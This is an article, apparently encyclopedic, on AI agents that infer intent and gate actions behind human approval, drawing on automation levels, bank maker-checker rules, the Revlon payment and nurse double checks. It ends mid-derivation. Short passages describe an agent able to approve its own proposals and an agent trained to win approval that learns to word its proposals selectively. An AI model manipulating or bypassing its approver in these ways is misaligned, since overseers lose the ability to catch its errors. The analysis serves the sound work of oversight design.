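# AI agents that infer what people want and ask approval before acting

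## What it means to put inferred intent behind an approval

Some AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by operating software such as a calendar, an inbox or a payment account) infer what a person wants, but may act on that conclusion only with the person's approval. They combine two older ideas, that a machine should do only what a person has authorized and that it should learn the person's preferences and act on them without waiting for orders. Inferred intent is what an agent concludes a person wants, beyond what the person has said. An approval gate blocks an action until the person, or a stand-in for that person, approves it.

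For example, a manager named Marta might type "clear my Friday" to the assistant that runs her calendar because she wants the day for a funding application, which she hasn't mentioned. She has a weekly team meeting that day, an interview with a job candidate, lunch with a colleague and a dentist's appointment. Her request doesn't specify whether "clear" means delete, decline or move, whether it covers private appointments, or what to tell the other people.

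### Explicit orders and inferred preferences

If an agent acts only on explicit authorization, an order to clear Friday covers nothing else. The agent may take the order literally and delete all four entries, including the dentist appointment, without writing to the candidate, because nobody authorized a message. Or it may ask Marta about everything the order leaves open: whether to delete or move the entries, whether to include the dentist appointment, which day to move them to, and what to tell the candidate. Answering these questions would take her as long as doing the job herself.

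People have long complained that machines take commands too literally. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, traces this complaint to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who compared the computer to the Golem of Jewish legend because it does what its makers programmed it to do, which may not be what its users want or expect. Sheridan's example is the crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The pilot wanted to descend faster but selected an autopilot mode that began a climb, because the aircraft was below the selected altitude. He then disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle, which switched the automatic throttle into a mode that does not control airspeed. Neither the two pilots nor the observer noticed the switch, and the aircraft slowed and hit the seawall. The automation responded to each command exactly as its designers had specified, but that only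 partly explains the crash, since the accident report also cited workload and fatigue.

An agent that acts on inferred preferences would serve Marta better when it infers correctly. It finds the funding deadline in her email and concludes that she needs time to write. Without asking her anything, it moves the team meeting to Monday and the lunch to the following week, offers the candidate Tuesday, and leaves the dentist's appointment in place. But the same three words could also mean that she is going away for a long weekend, and then the dentist's appointment is the one she most needs to move. Or the candidate may have already bought a train ticket, and Marta would have kept the interview if asked. The agent acts with the same confidence in all of these cases, and it sends the messages before she learns of them.

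Even an agent that correctly guesses what a user wants may lack permission to do it. Marta might well want the interview moved and still object to software writing to a candidate in her name. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for agents that operate ordinary software, separating the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. It points out that even a click, which is about the simplest action there is, can confirm something destructive.

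### Three ways to combine them

The most familiar hybrid is propose-then-confirm, in which the agent proposes a specific action and waits for a yes or no. The assistant makes all the inferences described above, then shows Marta the result: move the team meeting to Monday at ten, move the lunch, send the candidate this message, and keep the dentist appointment. The assistant is the proposer and Marta is the approver, and her yes covers only the actions on the screen. Banks split the same two roles between employees under what they call maker-checker rules.

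Ensuring that the assistant takes only the action the user approved requires some engineering. Suppose Marta approves the list at noon, and the Monday slot fills up five minutes later. If the assistant then picks Monday at four instead, it has taken an action she never saw. Chen and colleagues mention a general form of this fault, the time-of-check/time-of-use failure, in which the state of the software changes between checking and acting. The remedy is to bind each approval to the exact action shown, so that a changed action needs a new approval.

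An approval-directed agent instead picks the action that it predicts its overseer would rate highest on reflection, and it need not stop to ask. For each thing it could do about Friday, the assistant estimates how Marta would judge that action if she had the time and the facts to think it over. This differs from guessing what she wants and then finding the most effective way to get it. Telling the candidate that Marta is ill might be the surest way to free the morning. An agent that aims only to free the morning has some reason to send that message, while an approval-directed agent should reject it because Marta would rate the lie badly. The approval for each action comes beforehand from a model of Marta, and the design gives the real Marta no chance to say no. If the assistant has misread her, it will mispredict her approval too, probably in the same direction.

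In the remaining hybrid, the real approval comes before any request. Marta sets an action envelope, the limits within which the agent may act on its own inference. Last month she told the assistant that it may move internal meetings by up to a week and decline optional ones, but may not write to anyone outside the company or touch private appointments. When she types "clear my Friday", the assistant immediately moves the team meeting and the lunch. It leaves the interview and the dentist appointment where they are unless she says otherwise. The assistant still infers what she wants from the day, but she approved a class of actions, most of which she had not pictured at the time.

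Software agents already run inside limits of this kind. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe nested layers of containment, from a sandbox around the program through file and network restrictions to caps on spending, each layer constraining the one inside it. They say such a sandbox makes possible the "full-auto" mode of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, because it limits the damage the agent can do. They also note that tighter limits reduce both the possible damage and the agent's usefulness, so a designer looks for the tightest limits that still let the agent finish its task. Limits on single actions can also miss their combined effect. For example, an agent could move six internal meetings to Monday, each within the rules, and leave Marta with a schedule she would never have approved.

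In practice, designers mix the forms. The approval gate that Huang and Zhou describe first applies deny rules, which block some actions, and then allow rules, which let low-risk actions proceed. A person reviews only the remaining actions. Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether they can be undone and how much harm a mistake would do. Marta's assistant might then decline an optional meeting without asking, always refuse to delete another person's event, and ask her about the interview. Someone still has to write the rules, and if the system wrongly classes an action as low-risk, Marta is never asked about it.

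### Levels of automation

Engineers were describing differences like these long before AI assistants existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people and computers could share control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Fully autonomous machines were out of reach at the time, so Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation, from a person who does everything to a computer that decides everything, as a way to get some of the benefits of autonomy.

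Most people know the levels from a condensed list that Sheridan and two co-authors published in 2000. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces its wording. At level 4, the computer suggests one alternative. At level 5, also called management by consent, it "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6, also called management by exception, it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". At level 7, it acts and then necessarily informs the human.

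Propose-then-confirm is level 5. At level 6, the assistant would instead tell Marta that it will make these changes at five o'clock unless she objects. The two messages look nearly the same on a screen, but if Marta is in a meeting and doesn't look, the assistant clears her Friday at level 6 and leaves it as it was at level 5. Sheridan's 2014 restatement makes this clearer by adding two words, so that at level 5 the computer acts "when and if" the human approves, with no time limit.

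The wording of level 6 has changed. Johnson and colleagues went back to the 1978 table, where the computer "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". The condensed list allows only a restricted time. This matters because a veto is of little use to someone who cannot use it before the deadline. Sheridan worries that when an automatic system alerts air traffic controllers to a possible collision, they may not have time to drop an unrelated task, understand the situation, decide, and communicate the decision.

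The other designs fit the scale less well. An agent that acts freely on inferred preferences belongs at level 7 or above, depending on how much it tells Marta afterwards. An approval-directed agent that never consults her belongs there too, because the scale covers what a person does and has no level for what a computer predicts a person would do. The action envelope is at level 7 or above for the team meeting and at level 5 for the interview, if the assistant asks about it. The scale has no place for Marta's approval from last month because, as Johnson and colleagues point out, the full title of the 1978 table limits it to "a single elemental decisive step". Clearing a Friday takes many steps, and approving an envelope means approving steps that nobody has thought of yet.

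Researchers still use the levels. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) sorts data-analysis tools by them and finds only five of the ten in use. One tool groups documents by topic, proposes merging or splitting groups, and gives the user some time to accept or decline. Among critics of the levels, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. It treats the two as separate dimensions, so a designer can aim for a high level of both.

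### What approval adds, and how it can fail

The hybrids are meant to achieve a high level of both. The assistant infers what Marta wants and proposes it, so she does not have to spell out every detail or answer a string of questions. Her approval gives the assistant the authority to act, which inference cannot, and lets her catch wrong guesses. In Johnson and colleagues' terms, a machine can be self-sufficient, meaning able to do the whole task without help, and still have no self-directedness, because a person decides whether it acts. Marta's assistant could find the new slots and draft the messages unaided, but send none of them without her approval.

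How much protection this gives depends on the catch rate, the share of bad proposals that an approver refuses. Suppose the assistant puts 200 proposals to Marta in a month and 10 of them are bad. With a catch rate of 90 per cent, one bad action goes through; with 20 per cent, eight do. In general, if a share *b* of proposals is bad and the catch rate is *c*, then a share *b*(1 − *c*) of all proposals is both bad and carried out. Without the gate, the share would be *b*. When *c* is zero, the gate prevents nothing, and Marta has been interrupted 200 times and has approved ten bad actions.

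The catch rate is different from the approval rate. If Marta approves 190 of the 200 proposals, she may have refused the ten bad ones, or she may have refused ten good ones and let every bad one through. So a high approval rate, such as the one Anthropic has published for its coding agent Claude Code, cannot by itself show whether anyone is paying attention. The catch rate also doesn't cover what the agent fails to propose. For example, Marta can't refuse or approve moving the dentist appointment if the assistant never suggests it.

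One fear about the hybrids is that people will rubber-stamp requests, approving them without judging them. This can happen from the first request, if Marta simply trusts the assistant or is in a hurry. Scrutiny can also decline as requests pile up, which is called approval fatigue; Huang and Zhou describe its end state as users who click approve reflexively. A better assistant could make this worse. If only 2 proposals in 200 are bad, somebody who says yes to everything is right 99 per cent of the time, and careful reading starts to feel like wasted effort. Human-factors researchers have worried about the general pattern for decades. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than eliminate them. Sheridan cites research in which taking people out of the decision loop made them complacent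 and too reliant on the automation. An approver is formally still in the loop, but the fear is that one who has stopped reading is in much the same position as an operator outside it.

The other fear is persuasion, because in propose-then-confirm the party seeking approval usually also writes the description on which the approver decides. Johnson and colleagues notice a mild version of this in the 1978 levels, where a computer that only fetches the options looks subordinate but may hold the real power if it can filter them and the person has no other way to learn what they are. An agent that infers what Marta wants is also well placed to infer what will make her agree. "Move the interview; the candidate is flexible" and "Move the interview; the candidate has already bought a ticket" can both be true descriptions of the same action, but she would probably approve the first and refuse the second.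 If developers train an agent to get its proposals accepted, it may learn to write the first kind, and Marta's catch rate will then fall even if she reads every word carefully.

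## Maker-checker rules, the Revlon payment and hospital double checks

Organizations required one person to approve another's decisions long before software agents existed. Banks do this for payments, armed forces for nuclear weapons, and hospitals for medicines. Their experience gives some idea of how often a second person stops a bad action and what that requires.

### Rules that require two people

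Under a maker-checker rule, one bank employee (the maker) enters a payment and a different one (the checker) releases it. Bankers also call this the four-eyes principle, and a bank that requires a third sign-off may call it six eyes. Payment software can enforce the rule by blocking the login that created a payment from releasing it.

The rule stops a mistake, such as an extra zero, only if the checker notices it. But it may deter theft before anyone looks at the payment, because a maker who wants to pay an invented supplier through his own bank account now needs an accomplice or a colleague who doesn't read what she releases. It gives no protection if the maker and checker plan the theft together.

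The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is stricter because a single malicious person could do much more damage. Under a 2013 US Air Force instruction, since replaced by *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), the rule's purpose was to prevent a lone individual from performing "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon. The rule therefore covers honest mistakes as well as sabotage. In missile silos, the equipment helps enforce it. A launch takes two keys, set too far apart for one person to turn both within a short time, according to *Two-man rule* on the reference website President and the Bomb.

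A bank's checker usually looks at work that the maker has already finished, but two people working on a nuclear weapon watch each other throughout. The US Air Force requires that each of them be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task, so a guard who knows nothing about warheads doesn't count as the second person. An older US Air Force text also requires units to report a violation whenever someone alone in a restricted zone has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if that person never touches it. By that standard, a bank would be in violation as soon as a maker could release his own payments, whether or not he did.

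These rules all depend on three conditions. First, the maker and the checker must be different people, and neither may be able to use the other's credentials. If the checker shares her password to save time, the maker can approve his own payments. Second, the checker needs a way to find out whether a payment is right without relying on what the maker tells her. Third, she needs real power to refuse. A junior clerk may have the formal authority to refuse but not feel able to use it when the branch manager wants a payment released at ten to five.

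Separate people and separate logins can do a lot to protect a bank from theft, but they do much less to prevent a mistake that the maker and the checker both believe to be correct.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

On 11 August 2020, Citibank mistakenly sent roughly $900 million, most of it the bank's own money, to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Citibank had required three sign-offs on the payment. It was the administrative agent for a loan that a group of investors had made to Revlon in 2016, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on. It had intended to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in Manhattan reconstructed the error in his February 2021 ruling.

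Revlon was rearranging its debt with some of the lenders, and Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to handle this while leaving the rest of the loan in place. The staff instead entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan, which triggered the interest payments, and tried to divert the principal (the borrowed sum itself) to a "wash account", an internal account that keeps money inside the bank. To do this, they had to set three fields, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal", to the wash account. The maker set only "principal", so Flexcube paid out the principal along with the interest.

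The maker and the checker worked in India for Wipro, an outsourcing company, and the final approver was a Citibank manager in Delaware. Furman found that they all believed setting the "principal" field was enough, although the bank's manual listed all three fields. The approval request sent to the manager already described the principal as set to the wash account. He replied that it looked good and added, "Principal is going to wash." Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but did not give the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning matched what everyone expected.

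Citibank had met most of the conditions. Three people at two companies on two continents handled the payment, and any of them could have held it back. None of them was trying to steal. But the approvers had no independent information about what the entry would do. They all judged it by the same mistaken idea of how the software worked, and the manager was also reading a colleague's description of the entry. A fourth person with the same training would probably have approved it too. Binding the approval to the exact entry would not have helped either, because Flexcube carried out exactly the entry they had approved. It might well have helped if the screen had shown the total about to leave the bank, since that was more than a hundred times the sum they had in mind.

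Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for its money back. According to the law firm Choate (2022), some lenders agreed to return about $385 million, but a group of fund managers refused to return more than $500 million. Those who refused included ten asset managers, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022). They argued that they had received exactly what Revlon owed them and had no reason to believe that a sophisticated bank would make such a bad mistake.

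The law usually requires people to return money they receive by mistake, Judge Park wrote in a concurring opinion (*In re Citibank August 11, 2020*, 2022). New York recognizes an exception, called discharge for value, which can protect a creditor who was owed the money. Furman applied it in 2021 and let the fund managers keep the payment. He thought it would have been "borderline irrational" for them to suspect that Citibank had made such a large mistake. On 8 September 2022, three appeal judges unanimously reversed the outcome. Judge Pierre Leval reasoned that the exception could not apply because the debt was not due for another three years, Claims Journal reports. The appeal court also thought the payment was odd enough for a prudent investor to have asked about it.

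Citibank took more than two years to establish that it could have the money back. In the meantime, its reputation for competence served as an argument against it. People outside an organization tend to assume that it intended any action that passed through its controls.

### How much a second checker adds

The value of a second checker depends on whether she catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose the first checker catches 60 per cent of errors. If the second also catches 60 per cent, and her misses are independent of the first checker's, she will miss 40 per cent of the errors that the first missed. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, of all errors and catch 84 per cent. If the second checker follows the first one's judgment instead, they still catch 60 per cent between them.

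If one checker catches a share *c* of errors and a second catches a share *d* of those the first misses, together they catch *c* + (1 − *c*)*d*. The value of *d* equals the second checker's usual catch rate if the two work fully independently, and zero if the second simply copies the first. Most real pairs probably fall between the two. If *c* is 60 per cent and *d* is 25 per cent, the pair catches 70 per cent of errors.

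To find *d*, an organization has to look at the errors one checker missed and count how many the other stopped. Neither checker's record is enough alone, because somebody who copies the decisions of a colleague with a 60 per cent catch rate will appear to have a 60 per cent catch rate too. For the mistake in the Revlon payment, *d* was zero at every stage, and it would have stayed at zero however good the approvers were at spotting a wrong account number.

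A second checker is better at catching some kinds of error than others. In a 2020 review of research on double-checking medicines in hospitals, Koyama and colleagues distinguish errors that arise within one person from errors with an outside cause, such as illegible text. Two people are unlikely to have the same lapse of attention at the same time, but the same bad handwriting can mislead them both, and this is more likely if one reads it aloud before the other has looked.

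### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Hospitals have tested double checks better than banks have, or at least more publicly. Many require two nurses to verify a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, each nurse works out separately whether the drug, dose and patient are right. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other something the second nurse is supposed to verify, for example by saying "this is five milligrams of morphine" while holding up the syringe. Priming may lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects to see.

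Westbrook and colleagues studied how nurses checked medicines at a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney over 22 weeks in 2016. Trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children, and recorded each check. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked a dose then compared it with the patient's records to find errors. The hospital required an independent double check for most medicines. Under its written policy, nurses were not to give each other details of the medicine before or during the check.

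The policy required double checks to be independent, but nurses independently checked only 36 of the 3,563 doses that needed a double check, or 1 per cent. They gave 92.5 per cent a primed check and the remaining 6.5 per cent an incomplete check or none. An auditor who counted only signatures would have found more than 90 per cent compliance.

| Doses in the study by Westbrook and colleagues | Number of doses | Errors per 100 doses | Doses with at least one error |
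|---|---|---|---|
| Double check required, two nurses checked | 3,332 | 72 | 40.5% |
| Double check required, no complete double check | 231 | 71 | 42.4% |
| Double check optional, two nurses checked | 416 | 29 | 26.2% |
| Double check optional, no complete double check | 1,161 | 37 | 33.7% |

Where the hospital required double checks, they made no measurable difference to errors. The error counts are high because they include any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, and one dose can involve several errors. After adjusting for differences in patients, nurses and circumstances, Westbrook and colleagues estimated that the odds of an error with a double check were 0.89 times the odds without one. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.21, so the data are compatible with double checks being fairly useful or slightly harmful. The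 interval is wide partly because only 231 doses lacked a complete double check.

The result provides little evidence about independent checks, because only 36 of the required checks were independent. Westbrook and colleagues could not estimate the effect of so few, so they combined them with the primed ones. They measured the checks that nurses in a busy hospital actually carry out when the rules require an independent one. The nurses may also have been more careful than usual because observers were present, in which case checking is normally worse than the study found.

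Double checks did seem to help when nurses chose to do them. For medicines that one nurse could give alone, such as vitamins and creams, the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower when two nurses checked, mostly because there were fewer dose errors. Nearly all of these checks were primed too, so priming can't fully explain the disappointing result elsewhere. Nurses may ask a colleague for help when they are unsure, and both may then be more attentive. Those with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. But nurses were also more likely to ask when they weren't multitasking, and a nurse with time to find a colleague may be having a calmer shift. The analysis adjusted for multitasking, but it could not adjust for everything about a shift that makes a nurse careful.

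Each required check also took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, not counting the time spent looking for her. Westbrook and colleagues estimated that the checks took about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital, which cost A$2.7 million a year.

Studies at other hospitals have had mixed results. Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies that measured either the effect of double checks or how often nurses performed them, and rated only three as good. One of the three, an observational study of 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, found that the odds of an error were less than half as high when a dose was double-checked. Another, a simulation, found no statistically significant effect. The third reported only how closely nurses followed the procedure.

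The largest of the weaker studies, a trial published in 1992, covered 129,234 doses in three geriatric wards. Errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses with double-checking, or by about 29 per cent. However, some errors were counted only if staff chose to report them, and error rates fell on all the wards as the trial went on. A trial with insulin also seemed to favour double checks, until the analysis accounted for the same nurses giving many of the injections. That trial used anonymous self-reports for the double-checked doses and patients' records for the others, which would have made double-checking look better than it was.

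The simulation comes closer than anything else in the review to measuring catch rates. Researchers planted two errors in a scenario and randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to work with or without a required double check. With the double check, a third of pairs caught the wrong dose and all pairs caught the wrong drug. Without it, 9 per cent caught the wrong dose and 54 per cent the wrong drug. The two groups handled different medicines, insulin and midazolam, so some of the gap may reflect nurses' habits with insulin. The numbers are also very small, since a third of the double-checking group is seven pairs.

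Still, the difference between the two errors may reflect how much work each check takes. Comparing the name on a vial with the name on a chart takes a glance, while checking a dose can mean redoing a calculation. In another study that Koyama and colleagues reviewed, nurses at a children's hospital followed most steps of the double check at least 90 per cent of the time, but double-checked the dose calculation, which required the most independent thought, only 30 per cent of the time.

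The simulation also recorded which checks were independent. These caught both planted errors more often than primed checks did, which supports the theory, though there were very few cases. No study in the review compared error rates between independent and primed checks on real wards.

Other simulations show how a check can take place and still miss the fault. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes an exercise in which hospital staff had to find planted hazards. Participants performed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* identifies 29 errors that staff had made before the double check and could still have corrected. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses went over the incorrect step together and failed to recognize that it was wrong. Double checks would presumably work better on a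 ward round than in an emergency, but haste alone does not easily explain why staff caught none of the 29 errors.

Koyama and colleagues collect several explanations, from interviews with nurses and from psychology, for why double checks can miss mistakes. Nurses start doing frequent checks automatically. Each nurse may count on the other to catch a mistake, so two together take less care than one would alone. A junior nurse may not want to correct a senior one. Even a nurse given no hints about the medicine knows whose work she is checking, and may check less carefully if she trusts that colleague.

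The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American organization that campaigns against medication errors, argued that hospitals should not give up on double checks. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* agreed that good studies were scarce but defended the judicious use of independent checks. Westbrook and colleagues replied that nobody had shown that independent checks work well enough to justify the resources they use, and called for a large randomized trial. Both positions fit the evidence, because researchers have hardly ever been able to observe the independent check that the institute recommends.

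In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 publications and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse contributed to nurses skipping double checks. Nurses also skipped checks they thought unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues warn that a record of a completed check doesn't show that anyone checked independently or even thought about it. They recommend requiring double checks only for riskier situations and giving nurses the time and staff to do them properly.

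### When the maker is an agent

In propose-then-confirm, the agent is the maker and its user is the checker. Marta and her assistant are separate parties, but they may not have separate credentials, because many agents work in the user's own browser or accounts, logged in as the user. If Marta approves proposals by clicking on a page that the assistant can also operate, the assistant can approve its own proposals. By the standard the Air Force applies to a lone person near a weapon, having that ability is already a violation, even if the assistant never uses it. A designer can prevent this by accepting approvals only through something the assistant can't reach, such as a prompt on Marta's phone.

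Marta can also refuse, and she has no senior colleague to offend. But if she rejects the new schedule, she has to correct the proposal or rearrange Friday herself, which is the work she wanted to avoid. She may also defer to the assistant because it has read every message and she hasn't, a form of what researchers call automation bias.

Independent information is harder to arrange, because a proposal by design primes the person checking it. The nurses in Sydney were supposed to keep the details from each other until both had looked, but Marta's assistant has to tell her what it proposes to do, and it will usually explain why. If it writes "the candidate is free on Tuesday", she has the answer before she has considered the question, and she may have no way to check it except by opening the candidate's email. So it matters that the assistant controls the description, even when it doesn't intend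 to mislead her.

Yet Marta has an advantage over a second nurse, who works from the same chart as the first. She knows things about her own wishes that aren't in her calendar or inbox. If she is really going away for a long weekend, she can see at once that the dentist's appointment shouldn't stay. Her judgment about what she wants is about as independent of the assistant's as it could be, but she may depend on the assistant almost completely for facts, such as whether the candidate is free or what a button will do.

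Approval should therefore catch wrong guesses about what a person wants more reliably than it catches wrong claims about the world. The Revlon payment fits this pattern. The Citibank manager knew the bank wanted to pay the interest and keep the principal, and the proposal he reviewed matched that. But the software would not do what the proposal described. If the maker had misunderstood the purpose of the payment, the manager might well have noticed.

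A designer can give the approver a better basis for deciding. The approval screen could show the candidate's actual email instead of the assistant's account of it. Ordinary software, separate from the assistant, could calculate and list the action's effects, such as how many people will receive a message or how much money will leave an account. The designer could also have Marta say which appointments she would move before she sees the assistant's choice. That would be closest to an independent check, but for many tasks it would make no sense, because she would have to do most of the planning she had delegated.

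If Marta spent 6.4 minutes checking each of her assistant's proposals, as the second nurse in Sydney did on each dose, 200 proposals a month would take her more than 21 hours. Most calendar changes need far less time than that, and some payments probably deserve more. Zhao and colleagues' advice to concentrate double checks on riskier cases seems to apply here too, but somebody or something has to decide which cases are risky before anyone has checked them.

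A second approver may not be independent of the first. If Marta and her deputy both read the assistant's summary, an error in it can mislead them both. A second copy of the model that runs the assistant has a similar problem. Boredom won't affect it, but it may well misread an ambiguous email the same way the assistant did, and for such errors *d* would be close to zero. A checker with different information would probably help more than one with better judgment and the same summary.

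### Two people to confirm a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies a person, for example by comparing a face on a camera with a database. An organization using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone.

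The article covers most of the conditions that older two-person rules rely on. It requires two different people who are able to recognize a wrong match, and "authority" presumably includes the authority to reject one. It is less clear whether their information must be independent, because "separately" could mean that neither person knows the other's verdict, or only that each of them confirms the match in turn. The recitals, the explanatory text at the front of the Act, allow the person operating the system to be one of the two. They also suggest that it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically, a standard the Sydney hospital's records would have met.

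Two people who check a face recognition match without speaking to each other may still see the same photographs and the same confidence score. If each rejects 60 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will stop 84 per cent. But false matches tend to involve people who look alike, so the faces that fool one person are likely to fool the other, and the true figure would be lower. Other evidence, such as proof that the suspect was in another city that day, would help more than another look at the photographs.

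The Act also makes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where errors can have the most serious consequences. In these areas, the two-person requirement does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The requirement was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027.

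## Email and calendar assistants that act, ask or stay silent

Some software assistants of the 1990s decided case by case whether to involve their users, depending on how sure they were of what the user wanted. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993), from the MIT Media Laboratory, describes assistants for email and meetings that acted when their confidence was high, made a suggestion when it was moderate, and otherwise stayed silent. A few years later, a Microsoft researcher worked out where to set the thresholds between acting, asking and staying silent.

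### Two thresholds set by the user

Maes and Kozierok thought the two existing kinds of assistant required too much work from either users or engineers. With the first kind, users had to notice where a rule would help, such as sorting mail into folders, then write the rule and keep it up to date. With the second, engineers had to supply a large body of knowledge about the program and its users, and the assistant didn't adapt to one person's habits. The MIT assistants started with very little knowledge and learned by watching the user. This approach can only work if the user does a lot of repetitive work, and is only worthwhile if different users do that work differently.

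*A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) describes the meeting assistant in the most detail. The assistant stores each invitation with the user's response, such as accepting, declining or asking for another time. It also records 32 details about the meeting, any conflicting meetings, and the user's day and week. When a new invitation arrives, the assistant finds the five most similar past cases, giving more weight to details that have been linked to a particular response. If Marta always accepts invitations from her director, the sender's name will matter a lot when the director writes.

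Each of the five cases then counts toward the response Marta gave in it, with a weight of one divided by its distance from the new case. Suppose she accepted three of the five, at distances 2, 5 and 5, and declined two, at distances 4 and 6. "Accept" scores 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/5, or 0.9, and "decline" scores 1/4 + 1/6, or about 0.42, so the assistant predicts that she will accept.

It also calculates how confident it is in the prediction:

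confidence = [1 − (*d*₁/*n*₁) ÷ (*d*₂/*n*₂)] × *n*/5

Here *d*₁ is the distance to the closest case with the predicted response, and *n*₁ is the number of cases with that response. Similarly, *d*₂ and *n*₂ describe the cases with a different response, and *n* is *n*₁ + *n*₂. Cases beyond a maximum distance don't count, so an assistant that has seen few similar invitations tends to have low confidence. A negative result counts as zero. For Marta's invitation, the confidence is 1 − (2/3) ÷ (4/2), or 0.67.

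The assistant compares this number with two thresholds. Above the "tell-me" threshold, it shows Marta its suggestion, and she can accept it or do something else. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and can report to her afterward. Marta sets both thresholds for each kind of action, so she can require more confidence for actions that are harder to reverse. If she chose 0.5 and 0.9 for accepting invitations, she would see a suggestion this time. Kozierok and Maes also imagined users adding conditions, such as letting the assistant act alone only when the meeting is far enough away. The do-it threshold is therefore an action envelope, with the assistant's own confidence as one of its limits.

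The assistant stores whatever Marta does as a new case in its memory. If its prediction was wrong, it explains the prediction and asks whether it misjudged the importance of something, such as the sender of the invitation. If she accepts a meeting that it expected her to decline, and gives the sender as the reason, it raises that sender's rating. She can also tell the assistant not to repeat an automatic action, or teach it with made-up examples. When the memory is full, the assistant deletes the oldest case, so new habits gradually replace old ones.

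This loop has a weakness if Marta accepts suggestions without reading them, because Kozierok and Maes's assistant treats an accepted suggestion exactly like a decision the user made independently. Suppose she accepts the meeting above this way, and an almost identical invitation arrives the next week. The earlier acceptance is now the closest case, at distance 1, and it pushes the declined meeting at distance 6 out of the top five. Those five are now four acceptances and one refusal, so the confidence is 1 − (1/4) ÷ (4/1), or 0.94. That is above her do-it threshold, so the assistant accepts the second invitation without asking.

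Maes and Kozierok saw the gradual handover as an advantage. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who favoured interfaces that people operate directly, had argued that a sophisticated and autonomous agent would leave users feeling they had lost control. An assistant that starts with almost no knowledge gives its user time to learn how it decides. It can also explain a suggestion by pointing to similar occasions when the user did the same thing. *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University lecture notes on a 1994 article by Maes, presents competence and trust as the two problems she set out to solve. She judges trust there by whether the user feels comfortable delegating, though a user who feels comfortable may still be wrong to delegate.

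Kozierok and Maes tested seven meeting assistants on several months of simulated invitations. They invented a research group, based mostly on real people, gave each member a timetable and preferences, and chose the members' responses to match. The assistants made far fewer wrong predictions over time, and their confidence in the wrong ones stayed low. But nobody saw the suggestions or decided whether to approve them, so the experiment tested how well the assistants inferred preferences, not how well approval worked. Invented people are also more consistent than real ones, and Kozierok and Maes expected the assistants to learn more slowly from real users. They had begun trying the calendar assistant in their own office but had no results to report yet.

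### LookOut and the value of asking

A user of the MIT assistants had to choose the thresholds by judgment, perhaps after looking at a graph of past predictions. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz showed how to calculate them from how much the user values each outcome. His assistant, LookOut, worked inside Microsoft Outlook, an email and calendar program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to look at the calendar or schedule an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or acted without asking.

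When LookOut acted without asking, it searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment, which the user could edit before saving. If it couldn't identify a time, it showed the most relevant day, week or month. Even its automatic action therefore produced something like a proposal, and after a wrong guess the user usually just had to spend a few seconds closing an unwanted window.

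In one mode, an animated character asked its questions aloud and accepted answers such as "yeah" or "go away". If the user didn't reply, the character waited for a time that depended on the estimated probability, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Silence therefore meant no, as it does at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

To choose among the three options, Horvitz assigns each a utility, a number for how good the result is for the user. Each option gets one utility for when the user has the goal (here, to schedule something) and another for when they don't. The values below are made up for illustration.

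| | User has the goal | User doesn't have the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |

If the user has the goal the assistant inferred, asking is worth less than acting because the user has to answer a question before getting help. If the user doesn't have that goal, asking is worth less than doing nothing because the question interrupts them. But asking is better than doing nothing in the first case and better than acting in the second.

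If *p* is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utility of an option is *p* times its value in the first column plus (1 − *p*) times its value in the second:

- Acting: 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*
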